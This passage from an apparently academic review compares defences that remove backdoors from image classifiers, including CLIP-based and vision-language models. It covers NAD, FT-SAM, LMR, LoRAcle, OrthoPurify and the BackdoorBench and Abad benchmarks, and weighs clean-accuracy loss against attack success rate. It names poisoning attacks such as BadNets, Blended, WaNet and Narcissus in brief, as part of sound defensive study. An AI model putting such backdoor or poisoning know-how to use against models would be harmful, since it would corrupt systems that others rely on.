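These results don't establish that NAD loses less clean accuracy than fine-tuning. NAD's average accuracy is only 0.23 points higher. Near 81% accuracy, one model's score on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so an average over six models has a standard error of about 0.16 points, before counting variation between training runs. NAD's 30-point advantage in ASR is much too large to be explained by test-set noise.

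Li and colleagues made two choices that may have helped NAD in this comparison. First, they ran all their experiments on WRN-16-1, a narrow 16-layer residual network. They suspect that fine-pruning did so badly because the network's last convolutional layer has so few neurons that backdoor and ordinary behaviour are heavily mixed there. Second, they set $\beta$, the weight of the attention term in NAD's loss, separately for each attack.

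A larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor, but at 50,000 the network lost more than half of its clean accuracy. Li and colleagues recommend raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable threshold. A real defender could do this with trusted images alone, but the accuracy lost would depend partly on how much loss the defender would accept.

The papers that introduced later methods tested them on other models. In the examples given earlier from those papers, FT-SAM reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 points, ANP by about 2, and SAU and I-BAU by about 6 each. These losses can't be used to rank the four methods, because the attacks, datasets and starting accuracies differ.

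### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to aim more precisely at the backdoor. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work in the network's last hidden layer. A trigger shifts the activations there in a direction that leads to the attacker's class. The defender can't observe this shift without the trigger, so the method computes a substitute. For each class $k$, it finds the smallest single shift $s$ that moves every trusted image into that class:

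$$\min_{s}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j \ne k \text{ and all } i$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the list of hidden activations for trusted image $i$, and $w_j$ is the list of the final layer's weights for class $j$. The method treats a class with an unusually small shift as the target, then fine-tunes the network so that it still classifies trusted images correctly after that shift.

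On CIFAR-10, the repair by Iwahana and colleagues lowered clean accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24% on average over six attacks and cut the attack success rate from 99.71% to 2.43%. The average loss of clean accuracy on GTSRB was 0.29 percentage points. Losses on Tiny ImageNet varied more, from 1.00 point against WaNet to 5.65 points against BadNets. Iwahana and colleagues tuned the repair for each dataset, setting the weight on the shifted images to 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet.

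On the same CIFAR-10 models, FT-SAM lost 0.87 points of clean accuracy and left an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.02%, both better than the new method's results. On GTSRB, however, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 34.09%, compared with 2.39% for the new method.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) also uses the geometry of a hidden layer. Its method, PGBD, averages the activations of each class into a prototype. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes that would move images from their own class's prototype towards the target class's prototype. PGBD requires knowing the target class, which the paper infers with Neural Cleanse.

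PGBD's losses on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.06 points against Input-Aware to 9.40 against Trojan. On Tiny ImageNet it lost 13.1 points on average, and 17.8% of attacks still succeeded. Amula and colleagues report an overall average loss of 7%, measured relative to the starting accuracy. The loss on Tiny ImageNet is 23% by the same measure.

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), report much smaller losses. Their method, LMR, estimates the target class $c$ and then adds a penalty for every trusted image from another class:

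$$\max\!\big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j + 3\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. The penalty disappears once the target class scores at least 3 below the highest-scoring other class, so a trigger has to raise the target's score much further to change the prediction. This phase can continue until the network recognises images of the target class no better than by guessing. LMR then prunes the inputs to the final layer whose weights for that class changed most, and a short round of fine-tuning restores accuracy on the class.

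Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 (BadNets, Trojan, Blended, CL, SIG, WaNet and DFST), LMR lowered average clean accuracy from 95.8% to 95.2% and ASR from 98.1% to 0.5%. The average loss of 0.6 points would be 1.1 points without the WaNet model, whose accuracy rose from 93.10% to 95.50%. That model started about three points below most of the others, and NAD also raised it, to 95.46%, so both methods probably recovered accuracy lost to the attack.

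LoRAcle, the method introduced in *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026), freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the network's behaviour. It uses these adapters to find the likely target class. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class, much as Neural Cleanse does, and trains an adapter to give images carrying this trigger their true labels. If the reconstruction produces only a diffuse pattern, LoRAcle fine-tunes with clean images instead.

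Arazzi and Nocera tested 48 combinations of dataset, network and trigger. Clean accuracy after repair averaged 79.1%, which was 0.9 points higher than before, and the attack success rate averaged 19.6%. The whole gain came from GTSRB, where a vision transformer improved by 9.1 points. On the other three datasets, gains and losses cancelled out. Many of the models had low accuracy before repair. Those trained on CIFAR-10 averaged only about 72% after repair, which had hardly changed their accuracy.

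LoRAcle reduced clean accuracy more when used against Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Even when Arazzi and Nocera supplied the target class, the repair lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.9 points for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and by 14 points for a vision transformer, from 52% to 38%.

A result on ImageNet-1K comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. Their method, OrthoPurify, applies to models that someone has fine-tuned from public weights. The defender subtracts the public weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ from the suspect ones $W_{\text{bd}}$ to get the update $\Delta W$, then briefly fine-tunes the public weights on clean examples to see what a harmless update looks like. Any main direction of $\Delta W$ that lies more than 50 degrees away from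 the harmless ones counts as part of the backdoor. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

Yang, Zhou and colleagues applied this method to CLIP ViT-L/14, a large image classifier built on a model pretrained on images and text, after a BadNets attack. The attack success rate fell from 95.29% to 0%, and clean accuracy rose from 70.70% to 70.90%. That rise is about one standard error if they used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

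This result covers a single attack, and the defender had the weights from before the backdoor was inserted, which the other methods do not require. In the main experiments, on models that answer questions about images, OrthoPurify lowered one model's score from 70.18 to 61.39.

The table collects the results by dataset. The number of attacks in each average varies, and a negative loss is a gain.

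| Dataset and method | Network | Clean data | Attacks | Accuracy before → after (%) | Loss (points) | ASR before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| NAD (2021) | WRN-16-1 | 5% | 5 | 83.7 → 80.9 | 2.9 | 99.8 → 8.0 |
| FT-SAM (2023) | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 1 | 93.5 → 92.8 | 0.7 | 100.0 → 4.1 |
| Trigger-activated changes (2025) | ResNet-18 | 5% | 6 | 93.7 → 92.2 | 1.5 | 99.7 → 2.4 |
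| Trigger-activated changes (2025) | ResNet-50 | 5% | 6 | 92.2 → 89.4 | 2.8 | 99.5 → 1.7 |
| PGBD (2025) | PreAct-ResNet18 | about 5% | 6 | 92.0 → 87.6 | 4.4 | 93.3 → 3.0 |
| LMR (2026) | ResNet-18 | 100 images | 7 | 95.8 → 95.2 | 0.6 | 98.1 → 0.5 |
| **GTSRB** | | | | | | |
| NAD (2021) | WRN-16-1 | 5% | 1 | 82.4 → 80.7 | 1.7 | 95.2 → 3.2 |
| Trigger-activated changes (2025) | ResNet-18 | 5% | 6 | 94.2 → 93.9 | 0.3 | 99.0 → 2.4 |
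| PGBD (2025) | PreAct-ResNet18 | about 5% | 4 | 97.9 → 94.3 | 3.6 | 90.6 → 0.3 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | |
| PGBD (2025) | PreAct-ResNet18 | about 5% | 4 | 67.5 → 62.6 | 4.9 | 94.5 → 0.2 |
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| Trigger-activated changes (2025) | ResNet-18 | 5% | 5 | 62.2 → 58.7 | 3.5 | 99.8 → under 1 |
| PGBD (2025) | PreAct-ResNet18 | about 5% | 3 | 57.0 → 43.9 | 13.1 | 96.4 → 17.8 |
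| **MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB together** | | | | | | |
| LoRAcle (2026) | four networks | 5% | 3 | 78.2 → 79.1 | −0.9 | 90.6 → 19.6 |
| **ImageNet-1K** | | | | | | |
| OrthoPurify (2026) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | small clean set | 1 | 70.7 → 70.9 | −0.2 | 95.3 → 0.0 |

Losses on CIFAR-10 are hard to compare because average starting accuracy ranges from 83.7% to 95.8%. NAD lost 2.9 points, nearly five times as many as LMR, which lost 0.6. But NAD's models misclassified 16.3% of images before repair, so the loss increased their mistakes by about 18%. LMR's models misclassified only 4.2%, so its smaller loss still increased their mistakes by about 14%. The method of Iwahana and colleagues lost half as many points as NAD on ResNet-18 but increased mistakes by about 24%.

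The clean-data budgets are not all equivalent either. LMR uses 1% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which is 100 images, whereas 1% of the training set would be 500. Drawing the images from the test set can't explain LMR's good results, because even if they remained in the final test and the network learned all of them, its accuracy would rise by only about 0.04 points.

### The same method in different papers

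When NAD was used to remove a Blended backdoor from CIFAR-10 models, the loss of clean accuracy varied by a factor of eleven across three papers, although almost the same share of attacks still succeeded in each.

| Tested by | Network | Clean data | Accuracy before → after | Loss (points) | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 5% of training set | 84.95% → 81.68% | 3.27 | 4.04% |
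| Amula and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | about 5% of training set | 93.06% → 80.79% | 12.27 | 3.84% |
| Yang, Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1% of test set | 96.57% → 95.48% | 1.09 | 3.50% |

In the first two experiments, the repaired networks' clean accuracies were less than a percentage point apart, so most of the difference in loss comes from their starting accuracies. The final accuracies were also close when NAD was used against the SIG attack, at 81.95% in NAD's own paper and 81.79% in the test by Amula and colleagues, but the losses were 2.41 and 11.11 points because the starting accuracies differed.

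However, a higher starting accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to a larger loss. The models of Yang, Xu and colleagues started even higher and lost the least accuracy, even though NAD used only 100 clean images.

Tuning is one possible reason. When Amula and colleagues ran NAD on their Trojan model, clean accuracy stayed at 93% and ASR at 99.76%, so the repair had almost no effect. A fixed setting could easily be too weak for one attack and too strong for another. Li and colleagues avoided this by choosing $\beta$ separately for each attack.

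The loss may also depend on how the backdoor got into the network. Yang, Xu and colleagues added backdoors to accurate clean models, and a backdoor added after training may be easier to remove without disturbing the rest of the network. None of the three papers tests these explanations against each other.

The poisoning rate can change the apparent cost too. Iwahana and colleagues and Amula and colleagues both ran FT-SAM on Tiny ImageNet, and the repaired networks ended with similar accuracy:

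| Attack | Tested by | Poisoning rate | Accuracy before → after | Loss (points) | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Iwahana and colleagues | 10% | 61.98% → 52.96% | 9.02 | 0.23% |
| BadNets | Amula and colleagues | 1% | 57.07% → 52.85% | 4.22 | 67.50% |
| Blended | Iwahana and colleagues | 10% | 62.28% → 53.50% | 8.78 | 0.17% |
| Blended | Amula and colleagues | 1% | 57.04% → 52.39% | 4.65 | 92.68% |

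FT-SAM lost about half as much clean accuracy in the experiments where it failed to remove the backdoor as in those where it succeeded. Amula and colleagues note that the defences did considerably worse on this dataset than in the papers that introduced them, and attribute this to the lower poisoning rate. This is plausible, but the two teams also used different networks and training settings.

Rival methods sometimes fail so badly that their average accuracy loss means little. Iwahana and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, ANP left ResNet-18 with an average accuracy of 89.88% but left ResNet-50, a deeper network, with 33.81%. Wu and Wang had already found that networks differ in how many neurons they can lose, so a pruning setting that suits one design may badly damage another. A defender would notice the drop in accuracy on the trusted images and try again with a gentler setting.

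A single failure can also greatly lower a method's average. CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights, averaged 75.73% clean accuracy over six attacks in the same comparison. On the WaNet model, it left an accuracy of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%, which is consistent with the network assigning every image to the target class. CLP averaged 88.83% over the other five attacks.

Arazzi and Nocera also report much higher accuracy after removal with their own method, LoRAcle, than with some of its rivals. The average over their four datasets was 78.2% for LoRAcle (counting only models whose target class it had identified correctly), 76.9% for ANP, 72.6% for fine-pruning, 64.5% for NAD and 54.6% for I-BAU.

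The averages for NAD and I-BAU cover only ResNet-18 and VGG-19, because the code for these two methods could not load the other networks. The excluded networks include the vision transformer, which was often the weakest model, so NAD and I-BAU probably started with higher accuracy than the other methods. The choice of networks is therefore unlikely to explain their poor results.

The rule for choosing the final model may explain more of LoRAcle's advantage. For LoRAcle, fine-pruning and ANP, Arazzi and Nocera kept the training checkpoint with the lowest ASR among those that lost no more than five points of clean accuracy. This caps the loss at five points whenever some checkpoint qualifies. They do not list NAD or I-BAU among the methods that followed this rule. A real defender would not have the trigger, so they could apply the accuracy limit but could not tell which checkpoint had the lowest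 ASR.

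## Losses measured when many methods are tested the same way

A shared benchmark removes many of these differences. One team trains a fixed set of backdoored models and runs every defence on them under the same rules, so no method benefits from an easier starting model or a more lenient way of choosing the final result.

### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues published the first version of BackdoorBench in 2022. They tested eight attacks against each of nine defences, and without any defence, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They used four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and five networks, for a total of 8,000 evaluations. They name TrojanZoo, which has eight attacks and 14 defences, as the most similar earlier benchmark, and credit it with studying the trade-off between robustness to backdoors and utility (how well a network does its ordinary job).

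The extended version of BackdoorBench has 11,492 pairs of attack and defence, from 12 attacks, 16 defences and four networks. Testing every combination would give 15,360 pairs, but some combinations are impossible. For example, SIG can't poison 5% of the CIFAR-100 training set, because it poisons only images from the target class, which make up 1% of the set.

Wu and colleagues ran each defence with the settings its original paper recommended, rather than tuning it to each case (*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Where a paper recommended no settings, they looked for values that came close to its published results and kept those values for other cases. They argue that a full search would need far too much computing and that a real defender has no rule for choosing the settings. Since most defences were developed on CIFAR-10, the fixed settings probably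 suit CIFAR-10 best.

Wu and colleagues tested defences on PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% poisoning and found that most weaken the backdoor without significantly harming clean accuracy. The extended version of their paper reaches the same conclusion. In both versions, the conclusion is based on scatter plots in which most defended models sit at about the same height as the undefended ones. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100%, so a fall of three points is hard to see.

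Zhu and colleagues give exact figures for nine defences, all with the same 5% clean-data budget. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR after each defence. The CIFAR-10 models are PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% of the training data poisoned, and the GTSRB model is VGG19-BN. Activation clustering discards training images that look poisoned and retrains from scratch. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) sets aside the 1% of training images that the network learns fastest, then trains the network to get them wrong.

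| Defence | CIFAR-10, Blended | CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | GTSRB, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.66 / 94.82 | 91.51 / 93.05 | 94.76 / 98.32 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.18 / 83.63 | 93.08 / 66.97 | 98.36 / 25.14 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.10 / 9.64 | 93.17 / 26.71 | 98.66 / 1.31 |
| NAD | 93.08 / 66.46 | 93.28 / 92.26 | 98.37 / 0.20 |
| Neural Cleanse | 93.00 / 87.53 | 93.23 / 82.31 | 96.41 / 7.30 |
| ANP | 93.24 / 82.26 | 91.06 / 13.31 | 98.21 / 0.10 |
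| I-BAU | 86.73 / 1.30 | 91.28 / 22.10 | 87.17 / 10.30 |
| FT-SAM | 91.07 / 8.27 | 93.69 / 6.23 | 98.76 / 0.04 |
| Activation clustering | 89.27 / 87.52 | 89.05 / 72.60 | 32.05 / 4.03 |
| ABL | 73.23 / 0.19 | 85.54 / 83.97 | 12.12 / 58.00 |

On this model, fine-tuning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and ANP each lost less than 0.7 points of clean accuracy against the Blended attack, but at least 66% of attacks still succeeded. The four methods that brought the attack success rate below 10% were fine-pruning, which lost 0.6 points of accuracy, FT-SAM (2.6), I-BAU (6.9) and ABL (20.4).

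Five methods raised the Input-Aware model's accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points, and six raised the WaNet model's accuracy. Both models were initially less accurate than a normally trained network, which left room for improvement. A fault in BackdoorBench's training schedule also left some of its attacked models under-trained, which makes such gains more likely.

Common attack settings make results easier to reproduce. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) follows BackdoorBench's attack configuration on CIFAR-10. In its tests, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a model backdoored with SIG from 84.48% to 90.80% and left an attack success rate of 2.37%. The final accuracy is within half a percentage point of Zhu and colleagues' result, a much smaller gap than among the three papers that tested NAD against Blended.

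Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. A lower score could mean lower accuracy, a surviving backdoor or both, and the earlier tests of FT-SAM on this dataset showed both problems. DER also depends on the attack. Most defences score well against BadNets on all four datasets, but scores are low on all four against Blended, which is almost as old.

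### Other networks in BackdoorBench

Most of the accuracy figures above come from PreAct-ResNet18, which had the highest accuracy of the networks Wu and colleagues trained in 2022. Without an attack, it reached 93.90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.44% for MobileNetV3-Large and 64.69% for EfficientNet-B3. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figures to training from scratch without special techniques. A loss measured on one of these weaker models may not apply to a well-trained one.

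The vision transformer ViT-B/16 is a better test because it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and reached 96.56% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and kept the defence settings they used for the convolutional networks. The table again gives clean accuracy and ASR. LC is a clean-label patch attack, and SSBA hides a different faint trigger in each image.

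| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.58 / 94.11 | 42.00 / 8.81 | 36.09 / 11.12 | 10.00 / 0.00 |
| Blended | 96.47 / 99.72 | 41.36 / 7.24 | 44.92 / 3.90 | 96.88 / 99.81 |
| LC | 86.87 / 99.84 | 33.03 / 16.40 | 40.68 / 11.17 | 87.33 / 99.76 |
| SIG | 87.01 / 92.60 | 44.46 / 0.78 | 87.01 / 92.60 | 87.60 / 86.47 |
| SSBA | 96.30 / 97.58 | 45.35 / 7.62 | 46.24 / 8.17 | 96.78 / 98.22 |
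| Input-Aware | 92.10 / 96.28 | 89.56 / 25.14 | 43.13 / 7.79 | 96.70 / 93.21 |

Fine-tuning, which was among the methods that lost the least accuracy on PreAct-ResNet18, lowered average accuracy here from 92.2% to 49.3%. The most likely reason is that its learning rate was much too high for a pretrained transformer and erased most of what the network had learned. A defender would normally adapt such a network to CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning it on clean CIFAR-10 images, so that can't be harmful in itself. However, the Input-Aware model lost only 2.5 points, which a bad learning rate alone doesn't explain.

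ABL's results can depend heavily on its main setting. In the extended version, Wu and colleagues found that changing this setting made little difference on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. But in their earlier tests on GTSRB with VGG-19, they combined five values of the setting with ten versions of the trigger, and 27 of the 50 resulting models had a clean accuracy of 0.48% and an ASR of 100%. Those models had evidently learned to assign every image to the attacker's class.

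ABL can also pick the wrong images. Wu and colleagues tested it against LC on CIFAR-10 and found that at a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 images it set aside were poisoned, but at a 5% rate, none were. In the 5% case, ABL's last stage trains the network to misclassify 500 ordinary images, which can reduce clean accuracy and does nothing to the backdoor.

An ANP setting that works better against one attack can work worse against another. When Wu and colleagues raised the pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10, the BadNets model's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 8.09% to 0.07%, and its accuracy fell from 86.93% to 70.27%. On the Input-Aware model, the same change lowered accuracy from 90.59% to 85.79% but raised ASR from 2.40% to 8.61%. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell whether a higher threshold will lower ASR or raise it.

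### Tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and ViT-B/16 at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single pattern optimised to mislead a network on many images. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code.

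Their undefended models are the baseline. In the table, a single figure is clean accuracy without an attack, and a pair is clean accuracy and ASR, averaged over the runs of that attack.

| Network | MNIST, no attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, BadNets | CIFAR-100, WaNet | ImageNet-1K, no attack | ImageNet-1K, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.90 | 76.87 | 68.52 / 97.41 | 67.05 / 47.87 | 57.72 | 65.15 / 79.66 |
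| VGG-19 | 98.96 | 72.44 | 71.80 / 98.04 | 51.65 / 34.15 | 67.70 | 68.44 / 83.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.14 | 79.09 | 70.39 / 99.33 | 68.96 / 45.29 | 69.57 | 70.48 / 79.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.06 | 91.09 | 91.20 / 98.93 | 90.56 / 45.50 | 82.41 | 81.01 / 79.85 |

Some attacks greatly lowered clean accuracy before any defence was applied. BadNets lowered it by more than eight points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and WaNet lowered it by over 20 for VGG-19. On ImageNet-1K, the clean ResNet-18 was seven points less accurate than the one with a BadNets backdoor. An attack shouldn't improve a classifier by that much, so the two models were probably not equally well trained.

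The next table shows clean accuracy and ASR after selected defences at 5% poisoning, averaged over networks and attacks. The undefended row averages the published baselines, leaving out Narcissus and AdvDoor on ImageNet-1K, where their ASR never exceeded 2%.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9 / 73.7 | 70.9 / 74.1 |
| PDB | plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counter the attacker's | 62.2 / 22.0 | did not finish |
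| NAD | repairs the trained network | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| Trap and Replace | confines the backdoor to one part of the network, then replaces that part | 53.3 / 17.9 | 14.4 / 11.0 |
| I-BAU | repairs the trained network | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Spectral Signatures | finds poisoned training images by their activations | 55.0 / 79.6 | 15.5 / 97.7 |
| BaDExpert | screens inputs for triggers | 82.2 / 87.9 | 76.9 / 69.0 |
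| Metasift | picks out clean training data before training | 12.2 / 47.5 | 71.1 / 0.5 |

These averages cover only the runs that finished, so subtracting one row from another gives at best a rough estimate of the accuracy lost. For example, BaDExpert's average accuracy is higher than the undefended average on both datasets, perhaps because its completed runs include more of the accurate transformer models.

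On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues rank NAD and PDB as the best methods overall, though both left average clean accuracy about 13 points lower than with no defence. Most of NAD's loss seems to come from one network, ViT-B/16. After NAD, the three convolutional networks had accuracies between the mid-60s and mid-70s, about the same as without a defence. If the four networks count equally in the average, ViT-B/16 must have dropped from 91% to between 40% and 50%. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the same transformer in BackdoorBench, and NAD is itself a form of fine-tuning.

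The trigger also made a large difference on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less against simple triggers such as patches, and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to remove. AIBD, a defence based on adversarial examples, and Metasift lowered its ASR the most, but reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace was more usable, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. On MNIST, it made little difference whether the attack was BadNets, Blended or WaNet, and NAD and PDB kept clean accuracy between 92% and 99%.

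As the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, ABL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.0% to 17.9%, while NAD's fell only from 65.1% to 62.1%.

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift did well on both measures. Its accuracy of 71.1% matches the undefended average, and its ASR was 0.5%. I-BAU and NAD left almost no accuracy. NAD's 0.1% is what a network would score by guessing among a thousand classes. NAD's average ASR was 42.9%, or three sevenths, at the lowest poisoning rate and 50.0% at the others. These averages suggest that each network repaired by NAD assigned every image to a single class, which in about half the runs happened to be the attacker's class.

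### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The ImageNet-1K results show that default settings developed on small images can fail completely on large ones. This doesn't mean that removing a backdoor from a large classifier must destroy it, since a defender would notice an accuracy of 0.1% and try gentler settings. Abad and colleagues consider defaults the only fair and realistic choice, but they acknowledge that using them "may (and probably did)" make several defences look worse than they could be.

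Wu and colleagues also used fixed settings, but they chose some of them to match published results, which came mostly from small images and convolutional networks. When they applied the same settings to a transformer, accuracy collapsed in their benchmark too. The disagreement is therefore more about how far each team moved from the conditions in which the defences were developed than about whether defences harm accuracy. The favourable summary from BackdoorBench covers one 18-layer network on four small-image datasets.

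A test on a single dataset can be misleading. Metasift was the best method on ImageNet-1K but one of the worst on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was only 12.2%. It selects a subset of the training data that it classifies as clean. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 may have been low because this subset was too small to train a network, since the dataset has only 500 training images per class. Metasift also acts before training, so its results don't measure the accuracy lost in repairing a network that already has a backdoor.

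Computing limits also affect the comparison. PDB, AIBD and compatibility clustering did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. PDB was among the best methods on CIFAR-100, so its absence makes the ImageNet-1K results look worse, although a defender with the same resources would have little use for a method that can't finish.

Abad and colleagues also measured how much each method's ASR varied across datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB were the most consistent. However, two of them had very low accuracy on ImageNet-1K and the third never finished running on it, so a consistent ASR is a poor indicator of whether a defence works on new data.

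Chance probably explains less of the disagreement about clean accuracy than about attack success rate (ASR). Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, using BadNets on ResNet-18 at 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, while ASR varied widely for more than half of them. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in five runs of Neural Cleanse, because it detected the backdoor in only some of them.

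### How often papers report clean accuracy

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences report attack success rate (ASR), but only about 48% report clean accuracy. For papers from security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%.

Some of these omissions are reasonable. A method that only flags poisoned images or suspicious models doesn't change the classifier, so detection rates are the natural way to score it. For a method that changes the network's weights, a low ASR means very little without the clean accuracy, since a network that assigns every image to the same class, other than the attacker's target, has an ASR of zero.

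Most papers that report clean accuracy test on only about three datasets and one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet.

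## What the same defences cost a model that was never poisoned

When a defence lowers clean accuracy by four points, most of that loss may come from the method itself and not from removing the backdoor. Retraining millions of weights on 2,500 images can damage any network, and so can deleting a few hundred neurons. Researchers can measure this damage by running the same defence on a network that has no backdoor.

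Most of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report this, and their own experiments include runs without an attack. The table compares average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 in those runs with the averages at 5% poisoning. The undefended figure in the last column covers all poisoning rates, not just 5%.

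| Defence | No attack | 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 53.1% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 55.0% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 53.3% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% |

Undefended clean networks averaged 79.9% accuracy. With I-BAU, accuracy was about 40 points lower without an attack, at 39.6%, and 38.6% with one. Most of the loss therefore comes from the method, at least with its default settings. The same is true of Metasift and Trap and Replace. ABL, by contrast, matched the undefended average on clean data but ended 27 points lower when 5% of the images were poisoned.

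On ImageNet-1K networks that had not been attacked, I-BAU left 1.2% accuracy and NAD left 0.1%, so a backdoor can't explain why these two methods destroyed accuracy in the benchmark. ABL left 69.7% accuracy without an attack, but at most 0.2% at every poisoning rate from 0.5% upwards.

These comparisons are rough because some runs did not finish and the clean networks are not matched to the attacked ones. A difference of one or two points could easily come from the mix of runs. Measuring effects that small would require pairs of clean and backdoored networks that differ only in the poison.

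### The never-poisoned twin

Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored network and then a never-poisoned twin. For the twin, they kept the same training recipe, random seed and order of images, but restored the poisoned images to their originals. They then ran the same defence on both networks, with the same amount of clean data. They call the accuracy that the twin loses the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a shopkeeper subtracts from the reading on the scale.

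BackdoorBench's code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained on a few poisoned images, usually ten out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues used a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%. Ten BadNets images had almost no effect on ASR, which was 0.86% for the twin and 0.77% for a network trained without the trigger. Ten Blended images raised ASR to about 13%, so for that attack they used a single image. They also bypassed the restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the clean model's accuracy loss by at most 0.35 points.

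Let $P$ be the backdoored model's clean accuracy before the defence and $P'$ its clean accuracy afterwards, and let $T$ and $T'$ be the same two figures for the twin. Then

$$\underbrace{P - P'}_{\text{reported loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{T - T'}_{\text{clean-model cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{(P - P') - (T - T')}_{\text{interaction with poisoning}}$$

This holds by arithmetic for any four numbers. The interaction is the clean accuracy the backdoored model loses under the defence minus the clean accuracy the twin loses, and it can be negative.

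Xu and colleagues measured all four accuracies for eight defences against BadNets, using PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. The backdoored models started at 91.64% on average and the twins at 93.71%. SAU lowered the backdoored models to about 90.25%, a reported loss of 1.39 points, and the twins to about 91.01%, a clean-model cost of 2.70 points. The interaction is therefore −1.31:

$$1.39 = 2.70 - 1.31$$

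For I-BAU the figures are

$$3.85 = 5.70 - 1.85$$

Both methods reduced accuracy more in a clean network than in a backdoored one. The published loss for SAU is about half the loss it causes in a clean model.

The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over eleven seeds. A run counts as cleared if the defence brought ASR down to 5% or less, and each row averages the cleared runs.

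| Defence | Reported loss | Clean-model cost | Interaction | Runs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 11 of 11 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 11 of 11 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 | 11 of 11 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 8 of 11 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 | 11 of 11 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 | 11 of 11 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 | 11 of 11 |
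| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 | 11 of 11 |

Fine-pruning raised the backdoored models' clean accuracy by 0.22 points but lowered the twins' by 1.05. Fine-tuning lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by a full point and the twins' by only 0.13 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.21). With twins that saw no poisoned images at all, the estimated loss was 0.07 points, with an interval that includes zero. The twins' loss under ANP is much less certain, with an interval from 0.39 to 4.60 points.

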